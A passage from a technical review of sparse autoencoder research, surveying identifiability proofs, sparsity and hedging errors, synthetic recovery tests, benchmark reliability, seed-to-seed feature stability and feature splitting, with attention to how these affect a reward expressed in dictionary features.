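Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that features are identifiable up to a small error under certain conditions. They assume that activations are sums of *n* hidden features with non-negative strengths. Each activation contains at most a fixed number of features, each feature is reasonably strong on average when present, and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. The demanding condition is that, among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature must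 be far below 1/√*n*.

In a test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. For a million features the threshold would be 0.1%, which co-occurrence in language-model activations almost certainly exceeds. A feature active on 1% of tokens would exceed it even if it occurred independently of all the others, and a feature for golden retrievers that always appears with one for dogs has a co-occurrence of 100%.

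Their definition of identifiability also allows splitting, so another dictionary counts as equivalent if groups of its features add up to the original ones. Two dictionaries could satisfy the theorem and still give a reward different lists of weights, because one has a single feature for "dog" and the other has features for several kinds of dog. Chen and colleagues also prove that their own training method, which adjusts each feature's offset so that the feature activates at a suitable rate, recovers all the features when their directions are random. The proof covers a simplified version of the method and doesn't extend to standard SAEs.

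*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimize the SAE's loss if the dictionary is large enough, almost every activation contains at most one feature, and no two true directions have a positive cosine similarity. The second condition is unrealistic because real activations mix many concepts. The third is even less realistic because at most 2*n* directions in *n* dimensions can avoid positive similarities. That would limit Gemma 2 2B to 4,608 features, far fewer than networks store under the superposition hypothesis.

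Even where the true features are the best solution, training may miss them. SAE training moves downhill on the loss, which reliably leads to the lowest value if the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. The SAE loss is not convex, because it involves products of encoder and decoder weights and because features switch on and off as the weights change. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that as long as each feature keeps responding to the same set of concepts, the loss is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed and in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, but not in both together.

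Tang and colleagues give an example with two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. Suppose the SAE's first feature activates on both and its second on neither. The error is lowest when the first feature adds (½, ½) each time, which leaves a squared error of ½ on each true feature, for a total of 1. No small change to the decoder alone or to the encoder alone reduces this error, and the second feature gets no training signal because it is never active. They prove that a stuck point like this exists for every grouping of the concepts into mixed features, provided an encoder can implement the grouping.

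Even zero loss wouldn't show that a dictionary had found the true features. Tang and colleagues show that when a dictionary has more features than the true list, many solutions have zero reconstruction loss, and some of them contain none of the true features. For example, Leask and colleagues' dictionary of nine colored shapes reconstructs every object without a feature for "blue". Tang and colleagues' analysis uses an approximation to the loss that is good only if at most about one true feature is active per input, so it is better at explaining how training can fail than at predicting how often it fails on a language model.

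### Sparsity settings and hedging

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built data in which features always came in combinations, and their SAEs learned the combinations instead of the separate features. Researchers have since traced other errors to particular choices in training.

One such choice is the average number of features active per input, called L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, constructed five perpendicular features, two active on average, with the first positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned them perfectly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. Its learned directions for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the correlation was negative, they gained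 a negative component.

Mixing features lowers the reconstruction error of an SAE that is allowed too few of them, because it can represent part of a missing feature through the features that usually occur with it. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the true features aren't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so better optimization doesn't help. An SAE with L0 set too high also learns mixed features, but it still learns many correct ones.

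This could distort a fitted goal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature because the two rarely occur together. If a reward depended only on Harry Potter, rewriting it in terms of such a dictionary would give a small negative weight to French poetry and to everything else that rarely occurs with Harry Potter.

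Nobody knows the right L0 for real networks, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a possible way to estimate it. In their toy models, the average cosine similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, SAE features were also best at detecting concepts at the L0 this measure indicated. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. The agreement on Gemma is better evidence than a toy model alone, but both measures are indirect, so the true L0 is still unknown.

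A dictionary with too few features causes a similar error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this in an SAE with a single feature. Suppose a parent concept occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with a child concept in 10%, both with strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If the feature points exactly along the parent, the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it toward the child, so that its child component is 30% of its parent component, lowers the error to 0.07. The SAE therefore learns a mixture, and in this case a stronger activity penalty doesn't prevent it. A reward that depended only on the child would appear as a positive weight on the parent's feature.

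To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. The shift shrank as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 features but never reached zero. Larger dictionaries also have more feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers, so no size avoids both problems.

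### Recovery rates on larger synthetic data

Three larger tests measure how much of a known list of features SAEs recover. Tang and colleagues ran one to check their theory. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used many more features per dimension and SAEs with the correct dictionary size and L0. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) added realistic structure, including correlated features and trees of general and specific features, and deliberately used SAEs with fewer features than the data.

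| Test | True features and dimensions | Active per input | SAE size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 in 768 | about 10 | 16,000 | TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recover 84–85%; ReLU and JumpReLU 0% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, features equally common | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 3,200 | TopK recovers 99.9%; BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, a few common and many rare features | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 3,200 | TopK recovers 43%; the others 7–9% |
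| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 in 768 | 34 | 4,096 | Best SAE detects features with an F1 of 0.88 |

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka are sparse autoencoder designs that differ mainly in how they limit feature activity. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. F1 combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of true cases in which it activates, and a perfect score is 1.

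In Korznikov and colleagues' second test, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not distinguish the one that recovered several times as many features as the others. The features the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most frequent. A fitted goal would therefore be weakest on rare concepts, which may matter most to an auditor looking for deception or sabotage.

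SynthSAEBench data should be easy for SAEs in one respect, since every feature is a linear direction by design. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the same activations, so the SAEs failed to separate information that was present. The SAE's detection errors would carry over to a reward fitted over its features.

A simple encoder may be too weak to satisfy the theorems, but a more powerful one does not necessarily recover the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches whatever remains unexplained. They reconstructed the synthetic activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data even better and recovered the features even less well, apparently by exploiting accidental overlaps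 between directions.

### Whether quality scores track the truth

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compare SAEs on proxy scores, most often from a suite called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's measures by repeating the same evaluation with different random seeds, tracking scores during training, and comparing three kinds of score with the ground truth on SynthSAEBench data.

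Two measures of SAE quality, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), failed when checked against known true features. SCR trains a classifier on biased examples, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then deletes the SAE features linked to the bias and measures how much of the bias goes away. TPP deletes the features linked to one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse. Chanin built an ideal SAE directly from the true features, and SCR at its standard setting ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When SCR deleted more features, better SAEs tended to score lower. TPP's standard score had no correlation with how closely the features matched the true directions. With 500 features deleted, scores on both measures got worse as training went on.

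Sparse probing, which tests whether a few SAE features suffice to detect a concept, did better. Its rank correlation with the match to the true directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 on concepts the SAE could be expected to cover. But SAEs that match the true directions to different degrees can get nearly the same probing score. At one standard setting, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.79, a feature's weight in a rewritten reward can be off by up to 0.65 times the length of *w*.

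Comparisons between similar SAEs are even less reliable. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each on Gemma 2 2B. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from chance with any confidence, and on several others a different variant scored best for each seed. Four of the seven were reconstruction scores, which are the steadiest, but *Sparse but Wrong* showed that the wrong dictionary can score better on reconstruction than the right one.

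Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on real activations by comparing fully trained SAEs with partly random ones. They fixed the decoder directions at random values, kept them close to random starting values, or fixed the encoder at random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on how well a language model could explain their features, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing specific facts through the features. If largely random directions do nearly as well, a high score can't show that a dictionary is close to the network's own features.

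So a higher SAEBench score is not enough to support a claim that a goal is expressed in the better of two dictionaries. SCR and TPP scores are no evidence that one dictionary is better. For the best version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, a large gap in scores is some evidence that one SAE is better at isolating concepts. Chanin could not check two of the measures against known features, because they need real text or a real model. Even a measure that passes every check on synthetic data may be misleading on a language model.

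### From synthetic data to real networks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails when features are linear by design is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways, and an SAE that does well on one synthetic test can fail on another. BatchTopK recovered 85% of the features in Tang and colleagues' data and almost none in Korznikov and colleagues' first test. Matryoshka also failed in that test but had the best F1 on SynthSAEBench. Recovery depends on the SAE and on how crowded the space is, how common each feature is and how the features co-occur.

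Nobody knows these quantities for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose 16,384 features in 768 dimensions because they estimate that this gives about as much overlap as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but the billion is a guess. They acknowledge that some real concepts may not be single directions, and that real networks may have structure nobody has thought to simulate. Synthetic data can also be designed differently, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' low-rank model, and an SAE's failures on one kind of data may not appear on another.

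Synthetic data also come with a correct list of features, because researchers chose them. They can therefore check whether an SAE split, mixed or missed a feature. In a real network, an SAE's dictionary might be a poor copy of a true list, or one of several reasonable descriptions of activations that have no such list. Recovery rates on synthetic data cannot show which is the case.

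## Retraining experiments: the same network with different random seeds

On a real network, researchers can at least check whether a dictionary is unique. They train an SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and count the features that recur. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that fewer than half of the features did. Researchers have since reported much higher figures, partly because they count recurring features differently.

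### How researchers match features

Reordering an SAE's features doesn't change what it computes, so feature 12 in one run has no connection to feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore pair features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest rule pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other run, even if several features end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules and got almost the same set of matched features.

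A pair of features usually counts as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two trained dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, no pair of features reached 0.7. Matched features can still differ, however. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, their weights in a rewritten reward can differ by up to 0.77 times the length of *w*.

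### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with different random seeds on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. A feature counted as shared only if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same feature in the other SAE both when comparing encoder directions and when comparing decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

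They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M. About 35% of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that goes to zero. Further runs might therefore keep producing new features.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in a single run also scored well. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, which scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages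 other than English. An auditor who finds an interpretable feature therefore can't assume that another run would have produced it.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Agreement among those SAEs may come partly from the shared starting point, which can hide how much their features depend on the seed.

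Gerasimov and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small language model. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and trained on the same billion tokens. For every feature in one run, they computed a reappearance probability, which is the share of the other 95 runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's direction. The average was about 0.75. They call a feature stable if its probability is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. They found that 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% fell in between.

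They repeated the test with other SAE designs on the same layer:

| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
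| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. SAEs with an L1 penalty are by far the most repeatable, but they reconstruct the activations less well. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain their advantage, since TopK SAEs with 32 active features explain about as much variance as L1 SAEs with 91 but have far more unstable features. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features. Differences of a few points mean little, because a separate comparison of layers in the same paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable features for what looks like the same TopK setting.

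Stability also depends on the layer. In GPT-2, 22% of the features at layer 4 were unstable, compared with 3% at layer 10. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then leveled off near 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly.

Lim and colleagues found a sharper dependence on sparsity in Pythia 70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. They trained three SAEs at each setting and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. With 256, most features were rarely or never active, and only about 16% of the rest were stable.

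### Why the counts disagree

The average reappearance probability of 75% from Gerasimov and colleagues is the right figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, since both describe the chance that a feature in one run has a match in another. The main reason for the gap is probably that Paulo and Belrose require both encoder and decoder directions to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues look only at the decoder.

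Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, report both counts for the same SAEs, and the two can differ widely. For one set trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a match by decoder direction, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's test. Other differences between the two experiments probably matter too. Paulo and Belrose used a different model and a dictionary twice as large, and they recorded activations from a different part of the network.

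The better rule depends on how the reward uses the dictionary. The decoder-only rule suits a rewritten reward, because its feature weights depend on decoder directions. A reward fitted over features uses only the encoder. But two encoders can point in different directions and still respond to the same inputs, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Lim and colleagues matched features by decoder direction alone and compared their activations on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates. In well-trained TopK SAEs, the strict rule therefore probably misses some features that are the same.

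Even decoder-only counts differ widely between studies. Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable in one layer of a 70-million-parameter model, while Jedryszek and Crook found decoder matches for fewer than 10% in the same layer of the same model. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as large, but neither group tested whether this explains the gap. Training length could also contribute, since the stable share of the features Lim and colleagues could classify rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. A single percentage for SAE stability therefore means little without details of how the SAEs were trained.

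### Which features are unstable

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by setting some features to zero before the decoder rebuilt the activation. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. They measured the explained variance and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next word when it ran on the resulting reconstruction. Removing the unstable features had little effect on either measure, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

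This is good news for reconstruction, but it doesn't carry over to rewards, because the weight $w \cdot d_i$ doesn't depend on how often a feature is active or how much variance it explains. A reward could include a large penalty that applies only in rare situations, and an auditor would especially want to know about that penalty.

The descriptions of stable and unstable features also differ. Among features with reliable descriptions, "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable and 32% of the stable. A typical unstable feature responds to words containing "cran", and a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar expressions. GPT-5 sorted features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. Qualities that people hope to find in a fitted goal, such as flattery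 or caution, seem closer to the stable kind, but this is only a guess because Gerasimov and colleagues didn't analyze such features separately.

How closely features match across seeds also depends on how often they activate. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M and found that the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. The pattern is less consistent in Paulo and Belrose's results, where some unmatched features were active more often than features that recurred in every run.

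An auditor may not need to train several SAEs to predict which features will recur. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected every run to be forced to find the isolated directions. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models and, with rescaled inputs, somewhat less well on GPT-2. However, a high score predicts only that another run with the same settings would find the feature, so the method can't detect errors that every run makes.

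### Different axes for the same region

When a feature from one run has no match in another, the second run may have missed something, or it may have represented the same information along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. The unstable features of different runs lie mostly in the same subspace, and a simple classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one run worked almost as well on another.

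The subspace shared by the unstable features is large, though. Its effective dimension, which measures how many directions the features spread over, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for the stable features. We learn very little about the goal from knowing that a linear reward's direction lies somewhere in a space of 450 dimensions.

To test whether shared subspaces can produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They recovered the features in the plane with a probability of only about 0.25, although the runs agreed on the plane itself much better than chance. This shows that shared subspaces can produce unstable features, but not that they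 account for every unstable feature in a real network, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a geometric reason why such regions might be common. Many concepts vary continuously, and networks seem to store them as curved shapes. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colors form a bowl-like surface. When they moved activations along such shapes, the model's output changed smoothly, so the shapes affect its behavior. An SAE can represent a curved shape with a few features that together span all of it, or with many features that each cover a small patch. Across the five SAE designs they trained, they found a mixture of the two. For calendar years, for example, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

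Several sets of features can cover the same shape equally well, so autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn different sets. Suppose a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle, like the hour hand of a 24-hour clock. One autoencoder learns features that point to midnight, 8:00 and 16:00, and another learns features that point to 4:00, noon and 20:00. Either set can reconstruct every hour exactly from the two nearest features, but the most similar features from the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the usual test would count none of them as shared.

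If a reward is highest at midnight and lowest at noon, its weights in the first run are 1 for midnight and −0.5 for each of the other two features. In the second run, they are −1 for noon and 0.5 for each of the others. A reader would conclude from the first list that the system likes midnight and from the second that it dislikes noon. Both conclusions are right, but neither list makes clear that the preference varies smoothly around the clock.

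This explanation fits the reproducible subspaces, but Bhalla and colleagues don't compare features across seeds. They offer it to explain instability that other researchers had reported. Lim and colleagues have some evidence that it is incomplete. They found that matched features had the most similar activations in the most crowded regions. If each run tiled those regions differently, a feature there might instead match a nearby feature from another run that responds to different inputs.

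### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often defend a dictionary on the grounds that its features make sense to a reader, but such features can reflect patterns in the text, which even a random network passes on to its activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many of their settings, which covered a wide range of Pythia model sizes, these SAEs scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs for trained models.

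Stability across seeds distinguishes trained from random networks better than description scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most features failed to reappear across seeds. The difference from the trained GPT-2 held over a wide range of matching thresholds, even though descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly. Recurrence across seeds in a trained network is therefore some evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. The evidence would be stronger if the control covered more models and SAE designs.

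### Making the runs agree

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should choose and train SAEs for consistency and report it routinely, and they reject the conclusion that SAEs are inherently inconsistent. Their score is the average cosine similarity of features after one-to-one matching. It isn't comparable to a percentage of shared features, because a dictionary could score well even if many of its features fell just short of counting as shared. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs scored 0.82 and standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.47.

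Paulo and Belrose found the reverse ranking, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One likely reason is that many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were rarely or never active, which lowered the average. Song and colleagues also picked the most consistent configuration of each design. For TopK this was 20 active features per token, the smallest number they tried.

Other methods build consistency into training, and each has a cost:

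- Archetypal SAEs tie each feature to typical points in the training data. Their developers demonstrated the method on vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction with it on text.
- Ordered SAEs require the first few features to give a rough reconstruction on their own, and each larger group to improve on it. This gives the features a natural order and makes runs more consistent. HierarchicalTopK applies a related constraint, and it cut the unstable share from 10% to 3% while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.
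- Pooled dictionaries combine the features of several SAEs, drop duplicates, keep the features that recur most often and train briefly again. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this removed most unstable features without hurting reconstruction. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little, with two slightly up and two slightly down. The cost is the training of several SAEs instead of one.
- Weight regularization adds a penalty on the SAE's encoder and decoder weights. In Jedryszek and Crook's TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, it raised the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's test from under 2% to about 35% of the live features, those that training had not shut down.

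Jedryszek and Crook's gain is smaller than it looks because about 90% of the features died under the weight penalty. At 40 active features per token, the regularized dictionary had 1,699 live features, of which about 600 (35%) were shared. Without the penalty, all 16,384 features were live and about 330 (2%) were shared. The number of shared features perhaps doubled, while the dictionary shrank by a factor of ten. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, but they didn't train one. The remaining features did seem more useful in one respect, since adding a feature's direction to the model's activations changed its output in the expected way 13% of the time, against 6% without the penalty. This comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled regularized features, for which the language model failed to produce a valid description.

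### Is a more repeatable dictionary a truer one?

A feature that appears in only one of many runs may be an accident of that run's starting point. Repeatability rules out this error, and the test on a random GPT-2 suggests that recurring features aren't just products of the training procedure either. Song and colleagues also found that, on artificial data, features were generally more consistent between runs when they were closer to the true features.

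But a dictionary can be close to the true features and still vary between runs. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the SAEs had 160 features and the data only 80. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other, because each run used its spare features differently. An auditor who discarded every feature that failed to recur could therefore lose good descriptions of real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found a hint of this in their pooled dictionaries. Brief retraining made some features less likely to reappear in other runs, apparently because the less stable versions helped reconstruction.

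Conversely, every run can make the same mistake. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs learn mixed features when they allow too few active features. The loss favors this mixing, so a new seed won't remove it. They think most SAEs in common use have this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs are more stable when they allow fewer active features, so choosing the most repeatable setting could mean choosing a biased one. Song and colleagues themselves warn that high consistency combined with poor reconstruction may mean the features are incomplete.

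A constraint can also make runs agree by narrowing what the SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design imposes assumptions about how networks encode concepts, and that these assumptions shape which concepts it can detect. All seeds of one design share those assumptions. In the extreme case, if every run used the same fixed random directions as its dictionary, the runs would agree perfectly, but the dictionary would contain no information about the network. A method that increases agreement should therefore also be judged by what it gives up. Pooling looks better than the other methods by this measure because it gave up almost no explained variance, though it still inherits any errors its source SAEs share.

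### What a new seed does to the feature weights

These experiments compared dictionaries, not rewards, so their implications for a fitted goal have to be inferred. Rewriting a reward in a new seed's features doesn't change its values or its direction *w*, provided the sum over features also includes the error term.

The named features are much less stable across runs. If a scorecard listed 20 features picked at random from one dictionary, about 15 would have a match in a second run, based on Gerasimov and colleagues' average reappearance probability. By Paulo and Belrose's stricter count, about 8 would have a match on Pythia 160M and about 6 on Llama 3 8B. A scorecard of the features with the largest weights might do better or worse, but nobody has measured this.

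Even matched features can have different weights. If *w* has no special relation to the dictionary, the correlation between the weights of matched features is about equal to the features' cosine similarity. The two weights then have opposite signs about a quarter of the time at a cosine similarity of 0.7, and about one time in seven at 0.9. Most of these sign differences occur when the weights are small, so if a feature has a large positive weight, a close match probably has a positive weight too.

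In the clock example, suppose each run had learned four features, six hours apart, and that the second run's features were three hours later than the first's. Every feature would then have a partner with a similarity of 0.71, and a researcher would count them all as shared, for a match rate of 100%. But the reward for midnight would have weights of 1, 0, −1 and 0 in the first run, and 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71 in the second, so the researcher would describe the same reward differently depending on the run.

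A reward fitted over features can also change in value between seeds. With enough data and no strong prior, both three-feature clock dictionaries recover the same reward at every hour, assuming ideal encoders. If a sparse prior is strict enough to leave only one feature, the first run would keep the midnight feature, which is active only between 16:00 and 8:00, so its fitted reward would be the same at every hour of the working day. The second run would keep the noon feature, and its reward would be the same at 22:00 and midnight. A new seed could therefore change how the fitted reward ranks two new responses. The risk is greatest when data are scarce and the true reward depends on a region that each run divides differently.

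Adding up the contributions of all features that cover the same region removes much of this dependence. In the clock example, the three features' total contribution at each hour is the same in both runs, so a claim about how time of day affects the reward holds under a new seed, while a claim about the midnight feature doesn't. Finding these groups is hard. Bhalla and colleagues found that similar decoder directions are a poor guide, and got better results from statistics on which features are active together or exclude each other. They still call grouping features after training unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

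## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes: splitting, composition and absorption

Retraining with a new seed keeps the dictionary's size fixed, but researchers also choose that size. A larger dictionary adds features and also changes existing ones. Some features divide into narrower ones (splitting), others merge into combinations (composition), and some general features stop responding to particular cases (absorption). All three changes can alter a fitted goal, and absorption is the hardest to notice.

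### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, when they trained dictionaries of several sizes on one small language model. The dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a code that writes computer files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to have no pattern until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 features.

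"Towards Monosemanticity" uses the term feature splitting for cases where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific features in a larger one. The paper treats this as fairly good news. If a network's features come in clusters of similar ones, a small dictionary summarizes what a large one lists in detail, and the exact size matters less than it might seem. But the paper also found a pattern more complicated than a tree, because features could merge as well as split when the dictionary grew.

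Templeton and colleagues saw splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a single "San Francisco" feature in a dictionary of 1 million features became two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million. Some features in the larger dictionaries were new, such as a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest. Concepts that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to have their own feature, and the chance reached one half at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features for an even chance of having its own feature.

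Splitting alone does little harm when a reward is rewritten in terms of features. If the reward gives 1 to base64, three base64 features each get a weight of about 1, and a careful reader can see what they have in common. Fitting feature weights to preferences is riskier, because each narrow feature needs its own evidence. Preferences about strings of letters and digits give no evidence about the weight of the feature for encoded text. A penalty on the weights also makes the broad preference look less plausible in the larger dictionary, since three weights of 1 are penalized more than one.

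Splitting can also remove the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. The network's behavior may depend on the general category, which no longer has its own feature.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger dictionary is new compared with a smaller one. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, each twice the size of the one before, from 768 to 98,304 features. Each dictionary had between 35 and 44 features active on an average token, and the squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest.

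"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares dictionaries by stitching, which moves features from one dictionary to another. The test adds one feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and it is called novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now adds it twice, so the feature is called a reconstruction feature. Testing every combination wasn't feasible, so the paper predicts the result from the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary. Features with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the error, and those above 0.7 usually increased it.

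By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, or 43%, were novel compared with the dictionary of 768. Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher where this feature was active than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher.

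Leask and colleagues swapped the reconstruction features instead of adding them. They linked every pair of features above the threshold and exchanged each connected group as a whole. By alternating between adding novel features and swapping groups, they moved from the smallest dictionary to one with 12,288 features. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active features, so the larger dictionaries used part of their extra capacity to describe the same things more sparsely.

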